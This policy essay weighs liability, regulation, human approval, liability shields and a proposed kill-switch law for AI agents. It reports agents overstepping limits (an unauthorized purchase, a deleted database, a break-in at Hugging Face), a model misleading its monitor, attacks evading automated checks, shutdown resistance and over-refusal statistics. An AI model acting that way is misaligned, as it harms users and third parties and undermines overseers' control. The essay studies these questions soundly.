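Shavell's classic *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares the two approaches on four considerations. Liability has the advantage if companies know more than officials about the risks they create, because it lets them choose their own precautions. Regulation has the advantage if a company could not pay for the harm it might do, or if its victims would probably never sue, because the threat of damages then does little to deter it. The fourth consideration is administrative cost. Lawsuits are expensive but arise only after accidents, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones.

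Liability mostly suits small, reversible harms better than oversight before harm does. If an agent orders the wrong printer or cancels a stranger's dinner reservation, the company running it knows far more about the task than an official would and can easily pay for the damage, and an inspection would cost more than the harm. But people rarely sue over losses this small. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. A company whose agents caused a million losses of that size would owe about $31 million in theory but might pay almost nothing.

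One remedy is a fund that compensates people regardless of fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this the "net", alongside the "stick" of liability and the "carrot" of protection from lawsuits. He suggests starting with agents that handle money and covering unauthorized transactions above a minimum size, which would have to be very low to include a small purchase such as eggs. He admits that nobody has enough accident data to set the contributions, that the safest developers might stay out of a voluntary fund, and that companies may take less care if a fund pays for their mistakes. Letting the fund recover its payments from whoever caused the loss, as the American oil spill fund does, would reduce the last problem.

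Most of these judgments reverse when the harm is large and irreversible. A company whose agent shut down a region's hospitals could not pay damages for all the deaths, and victims might struggle to trace the failure to one developer's model. Inspections seem cheap compared with such a loss. The one remaining reason to prefer liability is that a developer understands its own model better than an official can. But an official who collects incident reports from every developer may learn something that none of them knows.

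Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the comparison into algebra. A company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. Society would like it to minimize x + p(x)h. But the company has only y in assets, and its victims sue with probability q, so it actually minimizes:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

In the model, a company that faces only liability takes too little care whenever some victims don't sue or the harm exceeds its assets. The regulator cannot tell how much harm a particular company might do, so it sets one standard for all companies, based on the average harm.

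A simple case shows how the two weaknesses interact. Suppose spending x dollars cuts a company's chance of an accident to one in x, so $100 leaves a 1% chance. One company's agent could do $10,000 of harm and another's could do $1 million. Both companies could pay, but victims sue only one time in four.

| Rule | Low-risk company spends | High-risk company spends | Total cost, including expected harm |
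|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $100 | $1,000 | $2,200 |
| Liability alone | $50 | $500 | $2,750 |
| One standard for both, no liability | $711 | $711 | $2,843 |
| $100 minimum plus liability | $100 | $500 | $2,700 |

Liability alone leaves both companies too careless. The single standard makes the low-risk company spend seven times what it should, and still lets the other spend too little. The combination does best because the minimum makes the low-risk company spend enough, while the threat of lawsuits makes the high-risk company spend well above the minimum. Shavell proves that this holds fairly generally, and that the minimum can usually be lower than a regulator would need without liability. The exception is a company with so few assets, or so little chance of facing a suit, that liability adds nothing. For catastrophic harms, nearly all of the incentive to take care would have to come from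 regulation.

The economic case for grading oversight by how much harm an agent could do is that a regulator able to tell the two companies apart would reach the ideal by requiring $100 from one and $1,000 from the other.

### Approval graded by stakes

Human approval allows finer grading than most official rules, because it applies to one action at a time. Yao's standard of care in *Acting with AI* requires confirmation before an agent does anything irreversible or financially significant, among other things, but someone still has to decide where "significant" begins. A check is worthwhile when:

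chance of harm × size of harm × share of bad actions the reviewer catches > cost of the check

Suppose an action has a 0.01% chance of causing harm, a reviewer catches 70% of bad actions, and each check costs $2 of the reviewer's time. If the harm would cost $500, the check is worth 0.0001 × $500 × 0.7, or $0.035, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If the harm would cost $1 million, the check is worth $70, and the agent should have to ask. The check is worth exactly $2 when the harm would cost about $28,600.

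An action does less harm if it can be reversed. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the deletion took effect at once and the loss might have reached $1 million. If Railway's 48-hour delay had applied, the company could have restored the data after perhaps $500 of disruption, and the same command would have fallen below the severity threshold. Making an action reversible is often better than asking someone to approve it, because the action can be undone even if nobody was paying attention at the time.

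Nobody knows the chance of harm very precisely, but this matters less when the harm is very small or very large. If the true chance were ten times lower, the check on the $1 million harm would still be worth $7. If it were ten times higher, the check on the $500 harm would be worth only $0.35. An error of that size changes whether a check is worth making only for harms between roughly $2,900 and $286,000. In that range, a company might reasonably check a sample.

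A harder problem is that the person who makes the check may not be the person it protects. Reading a request takes $2 of the user's time, while a stranger loses the refrigerated cargo if the user doesn't read it. A user who would owe the stranger nothing for the loss will skip checks that are well worth making. Liability makes approval work better because it gives whoever chooses the settings a reason to consider other people's losses.

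### Whether people really check

The 70% catch rate is far too high for routine approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve them.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

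With a catch rate of 13.6%, a $2 check is worthwhile only for harms above about $147,000. Late in a long session, that threshold rises to $400,000. Asking for approval more often therefore makes each check less valuable, and a company that requires approval for everything may get less protection than one that rarely requires it.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in the result, and the testers might have cared more if they had been working on their own projects. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. If adding a routine human check to the automated one catches only six more commands in 1,053, the human check is worth $2 only when the harm would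 exceed about $3.5 million.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have given the agent different kinds of work under each setting.

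Many users had already stopped reviewing. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may suit people better.

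People also pay more attention when they review a whole plan than when they review a single request. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but a reviewer is more likely to object to "delete the old storage volume" when it is one of five steps in a plan than when it is the 60th request of the afternoon.

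Automated checks can also fail. In a trial by Apollo Research, 7% of attacks designed to defeat Anthropic's check still got through after the company had strengthened it. An AI monitor can also be misled by another model's excuses, as one of Anthropic's was when it read Mythos 5's reasoning. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It makes sense for software to handle routine requests and for people to review the few actions above the $3.5 million threshold, or whatever threshold a company's own figures support.

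### The moral crumple zone

Approval that catches so little may still supply a person to blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system absorbs blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs impact, but protects the technology's reputation rather than a person. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to do so. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

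The backup driver in the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors never charged Uber. She was not blameless, but a company that asks someone to watch an empty road for hours in case a computer makes a mistake should expect that person's attention to wander.

The same thing will happen with agents if courts treat every click on "approve" as a decision to accept the risk. Developers would then have a reason to ask for approval constantly, which wears reviewers out. Courts could avoid this by asking how many ordinary reviewers would have caught the problem. If 95 in 100 professionals would have approved the same command after a long session, it is hard to call one of them careless.

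Even if all 95 were careless, as a developer might argue, the developer can foresee their habit because its own industry has measured it. Courts do sometimes find a practice unreasonable even though everyone shares it, but a company that relies on approvals it knows to be nearly worthless has still chosen a poor precaution. Approval should shift liability to the reviewer mainly when the danger was plain from the request and the reviewer had the time and authority to refuse.

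### Whether limits on agents are paternalistic

Some users also object that approvals and other limits treat adults like children. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against it in *On Liberty* (1859), where he held that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good.

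By that definition, the objection does not apply to most of these limits. A rule that stops an agent from guessing a port's password protects the rival whose cargo would spoil. The freight company may find the rule annoying or too strict, but the rule is no more paternalistic than a speed limit outside a school. The man who wanted a place in the full fitness class had no right to risk another member's place, so a limit protecting that member did not override any choice that was his to make.

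The objection is strong against limits that protect only the user. A programmer might want her agent to work all night on her own machine, on a project she owns and has backed up, where nobody else can lose anything. A law that required her to approve each command would be protecting her from a risk she understands and wants to take. It would also fail to protect her, because after 50 requests she would probably approve anything.

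A request for confirmation, however, is a very mild interference. Mill himself thought it acceptable to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if he did not know the danger, because he presumably did not want to fall into the river. An agent that asks before buying $31 of eggs does much the same, since it checks what the user wants and then obeys. The requests become paternalistic when a user who knows the risk wants to turn them off and can't.

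This suggests letting people waive protection against their own losses. But clicking "don't ask again" in the middle of a task may not be a meaningful waiver, because the user has usually not thought about what the agent might do next month. A narrower waiver, such as permission to spend up to $50 a week on groceries without asking, would be easier to understand. American courts are also wary of waivers that people have no real chance to refuse. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form that a hospital patient had signed before being admitted, giving up the right to sue for negligence.

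A user cannot waive other people's protection, and in many cases a loss that begins with the user spreads to other people. PocketOS could have accepted the risk to its own database, but the car rental businesses and their customers would still have lost their bookings. In such cases, the law could enforce the waiver between the user and the developer while still allowing other people to sue.

Limits on an agent are not paternalistic toward it, even if it predicts consequences better than its supervisor does, because they exist to protect people. Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AI systems rights does not show otherwise, because it rests on human safety. Good foresight also does not show that an agent needs less restraint, since Mythos 5 could predict harm when asked and often went ahead anyway.

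### Whether liability makes people too careful

Limits that protect third parties can still be excessive, and so can the caution that liability produces. The most evidence comes from medicine. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared American states using the records of elderly patients with serious heart disease. Hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that had directly limited malpractice liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In a 2019 study, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber examined the American military health system, where service members on active duty could not sue over treatment at military hospitals. Their inpatient care at those hospitals cost about 5% less, without measurably worse results.

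Some of the extra care under liability was therefore probably useless to patients. But doctors have an unusual reason to order it, because an unnecessary scan protects them from a lawsuit while an insurer or the government pays. An AI developer loses customers if it makes its agent too cautious, so it bears more of the harm from that caution. It doesn't bear all of the harm, because a refusal can also hurt people who would have benefited from the user's work.

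Liability can discourage new products. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examined the effects of a wave of American lawsuits over problems with jaw and breast implants around 1990. When the maker of one jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each device. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices, although most of the affected implants were unrelated to the ones that failed. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect the suppliers.

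The developer of a general-purpose model is in some ways like DuPont, since it supplies one component to thousands of businesses and may be the only defendant with money. If victims could always collect the whole loss from it, it might stop selling to hospitals or small startups. But DuPont had almost no influence over how the implant worked, while a model's developer shapes much of what an agent does. The study is a good argument against making a distant supplier pay the whole loss, but a weaker one against making it pay its own share.

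Other evidence suggests that liability can encourage innovation. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that higher liability costs were associated with more research spending in most American industries, and with less only where those costs were very high. Galasso and Luo themselves found in an earlier study that limits on doctors' liability reduced medical device patenting, presumably because doctors who feared lawsuits had been willing to pay for safer equipment. Moderate liability seems to encourage safer inventions, but liability high enough to threaten ruin discourages inventions of any kind.

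To measure over-caution in AI models, Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. In their 2023 tests, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the questions outright. In a larger 2024 study, Justin Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. Developers have since reduced over-caution considerably. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model refused well under 1% of ordinary harmless requests, though those requests were less tricky than Röttger's.

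None of these studies shows that liability caused the refusals. Hardly anyone had sued an AI developer over a chatbot's answers when Llama 2 came out, and companies have other reasons for caution, including bad publicity. For agents, needless blocks matter more than refused questions. Cursor reports that its automated check blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted in about 7% of chats. The number of unnecessary blocks is unknown, and a court or regulator would want it before deciding that agents had become too cautious.

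Officials can also be too cautious, and they can act before an accident happens. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the restriction later that month. A lawsuit over the same flaw would have taken years but would not have cut off users who had done nothing wrong.

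### Protection from lawsuits in return for safety measures

Several legislators have tried to get oversight without over-caution by offering developers a trade. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect a developer from liability for errors its system makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it. In return, the developer would have to publish and update documents on the system's training data, limits and known failures. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

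The RISE Act assumes that an expert who knows a system's weaknesses will catch its mistakes. That is plausible when a doctor asks the system for a second opinion on one scan, but much less so when the doctor supervises an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions a day. In the second case, the bill would turn the doctor into a moral crumple zone. Haykel adds that AI companies have no settled standards for disclosure, so professionals might receive incomplete or outdated information and still bear full responsibility.

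As Haykel describes the 2025 version of California's SB 813, the bill would initially have had the state's attorney general license private organizations to audit developers. A developer that passed would have had an affirmative defense, a legal argument that can defeat a claim, against suits over personal injury or property damage. Haykel worried that the auditors would compete for customers by being lenient, that the attorney general would lack the expertise to notice, and that an audit might go out of date within weeks. He thought it unwise to protect developers while even OpenAI could not reliably stop its own agent from making an unwanted purchase of eggs.

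Legislators removed the defense before the bill passed. As of July 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), and several technology trade associations opposed it. The version that the governor signed on September 9, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission too and requires a state agency to set criteria for approving expert auditors by January 1, 2028. Nobody has to hire an auditor, but if a developer does and someone later sues over harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

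This reward is much smaller but better designed. A developer with a good audit can show it to the jury as evidence of reasonable care, and a victim can respond that the auditor missed something obvious. A lenient audit therefore can't take away the victim's claim. The drawback is that fewer developers may volunteer, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to do so.

Haykel suggests three narrower shields that would protect developers more than SB 813 does without giving them complete immunity. A legislature could limit the protection to one setting, as the RISE Act does, or cap the damages an audited developer might owe. It could also protect the developer only against claims by its own customers and users, who chose the product, and leave it liable to everyone else. The third option is the most attractive because it follows the distinction between harm to oneself and harm to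 others. A small business customer with no real power to negotiate might still deserve more protection than this option gives.

### Letting agents earn more freedom

An agent could also earn fewer checks by behaving well. Many places treat new drivers this way, letting them drive at night or carry passengers only after some months of experience. Users of Claude Code do something similar informally when they stop reviewing its requests after a few hundred sessions.

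A statistical rule can give the length of the trial period. If an agent completes n independent actions without causing harm, one can be 95% confident that its rate of harm is below about 3/n. With the earlier figures, a $2 check on a possible $500 harm is no longer worthwhile once the chance of harm falls below 0.57%, which takes about 525 harmless actions to establish. For a $1 million harm, the chance must fall below about three in a million, which takes more than a million harmless actions to establish. A user who has seen 750 sessions without harm therefore has good evidence that the agent is safe when the possible harm is small, but almost none that it is safe when the possible harm is large.

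The record also has to come from the same agent. A developer may replace the underlying model every few months, and the old model's record doesn't justify relaxing checks on the new one. The record includes only harms that somebody noticed, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterward. A clean record is still a sound reason to relax checks on bookings and routine purchases, but checks against rare disasters should stay because no record can be long enough to justify removing them.

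### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress want the government to be able to stop a model in the most severe cases. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others. These companies would have to be able to suspend particular users, cut off access or shut the system down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

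After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what had happened. The options the bill lists for companies range from slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities to shutting it off. Lieu describes the principle as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, though the request would not suspend the order, and it could also go to a federal appeals court.

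The power can also be used when there has been no disaster. One trigger is unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The others have no minimum harm. They cover a model that resists a shutdown, one that hides what it is doing from a monitor, and any "loss-of-control scenario", which includes pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Read literally, the last trigger might cover the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The proportionality requirement should prevent an absurd response, but it leaves a lot to one official's judgment.

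There is a good reason not to require harm for every trigger. A model that disables its monitor may do nothing else wrong for weeks, and waiting for ten deaths would defeat the purpose of the bill's emergency power. Yet the Secretary could issue an order only after finding that an incident "has occurred". If experts believed that a model was about to do something terrible, but it had not yet killed anyone, resisted a shutdown or done anything else on the list, the power would not apply.

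The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached other companies' servers, and the bill does define red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion covered the breach. Congress could fix this by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test.

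Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants officials to act earlier. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee, he compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, with officials able to block the release of models that fail. This would catch some dangers that a kill switch would stop too late, but it would also delay models that would have done no harm.

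Lieu wants Congress to pass the kill switch bill before the current Congress ends in early January. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and he wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. A rival bipartisan bill is the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as outside audits. SB 813 might survive the FRONTIER Act because its audits are voluntary.
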